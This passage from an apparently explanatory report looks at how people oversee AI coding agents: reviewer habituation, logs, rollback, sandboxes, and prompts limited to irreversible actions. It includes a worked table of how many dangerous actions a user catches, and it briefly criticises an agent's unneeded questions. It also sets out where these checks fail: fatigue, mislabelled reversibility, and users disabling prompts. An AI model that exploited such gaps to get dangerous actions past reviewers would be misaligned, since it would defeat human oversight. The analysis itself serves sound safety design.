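In their study of habituation, Yu and colleagues suggest measures that resemble calibration cues for teams that review agents' code. A team could have a second person inspect some changes after one reviewer has approved many in a row, or show reviewers how their approval rates have changed alongside the defects found later. It could also rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes. The study did not test any of these measures.

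### Logs, rollback and sandboxes

Some safeguards limit the damage even if a user trusts the agent too much and checks nothing. A log records what the agent did, rollback restores an earlier state, and a sandbox restricts what the agent can reach.

Logs help only if somebody reads them, and just 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions. A useful log must also be independent of the agent's account. Waypoint stores the command and output behind each completed check, so a developer can see why the agent considered it done. Felder and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's account separate from any independent check.

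Some agents already ask for approval based on whether an action can be undone. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without review by the second model, because the developer can inspect and reverse the edits through version control.

Being able to undo a change may also make people less careful. Some of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they could reverse the result or inspect it later. That is sensible if the whole job is reversible and they do inspect it later, but it is a mistake to assume that an agent's database changes are as easy to undo as its code changes.

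A sandbox is the strongest of these measures when the task can be done inside it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the user's machine breaks the isolation. A badly configured sandbox may give users false confidence, because it gives them a reason to stop checking without enough protection to justify doing so.

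### An example with 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, three of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. Ten are irreversible, including the dangerous three. The software can prompt the user about every action or only the irreversible ones.

If the agent asks about everything, this example assumes that the user catches 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% among the other 50, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. Her average is 11%. With only ten prompts, she finishes before her attention drops, so she catches 17%. She might also read more closely, because she can spend 50 seconds on each of ten prompts in the time it takes to read 100 prompts for 5 seconds each. The third and fourth rows assume that this extra time lets her catch 60%, which is a guess.

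| Design | Prompts | Dangerous actions she is asked about | Chance of catching each | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 100 | 3 | 11% | 0.33 |
| Ask about irreversible actions, same habits | 10 | 3 | 17% | 0.51 |
| Ask about irreversible actions, closer reading | 10 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| As above, but the software wrongly labels one dangerous action reversible | 10 | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

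Removing 90 prompts achieves little if the user's habits stay the same, because she still misses about 2.5 of the three dangerous actions. Most of the benefit depends on her using the saved time to read more closely, and on the software recognising irreversible actions. If it mislabels one of the three and she still catches only 17% of the others, she catches 0.34 on average, fewer than the roughly 0.5 she caught with 100 prompts.

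An automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of dangerous actions would catch 2.67 of the three without her help.

### What the designs cost

More checking slows the work. Waypoint doubled the review time, raised the agent's average working time from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes per job, and raised its cost from $3.29 to $4.15. Part of the added time and money went to extra tests, with an average of 7.6 new tests per job compared with 3.3 after built-in planning.

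Some designs also cause undertrust or have the same effect. The people who edited sound plans until the plans no longer worked would have done better to leave them alone. Hedwig's four unnecessary questions to a permissive developer would be a minor nuisance in one session, but hundreds of such sessions could lead the developer to approve without reading.

If a safeguard is too annoying, people may turn it off and keep using the agent. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. A design that works well in an hour-long experiment, where participants can't turn it off, may therefore protect few people in daily use.

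Users may tolerate a slow safeguard if they can save it for important work. After trying both planning tools, 14 of the 16 developers said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one said they would use it for a new feature but not for a small bug fix. But this leaves the choice to the person whose trust the safeguard is supposed to correct. If the programmer thinks of her database job as a longer version of code completion, she will probably choose the quick option.
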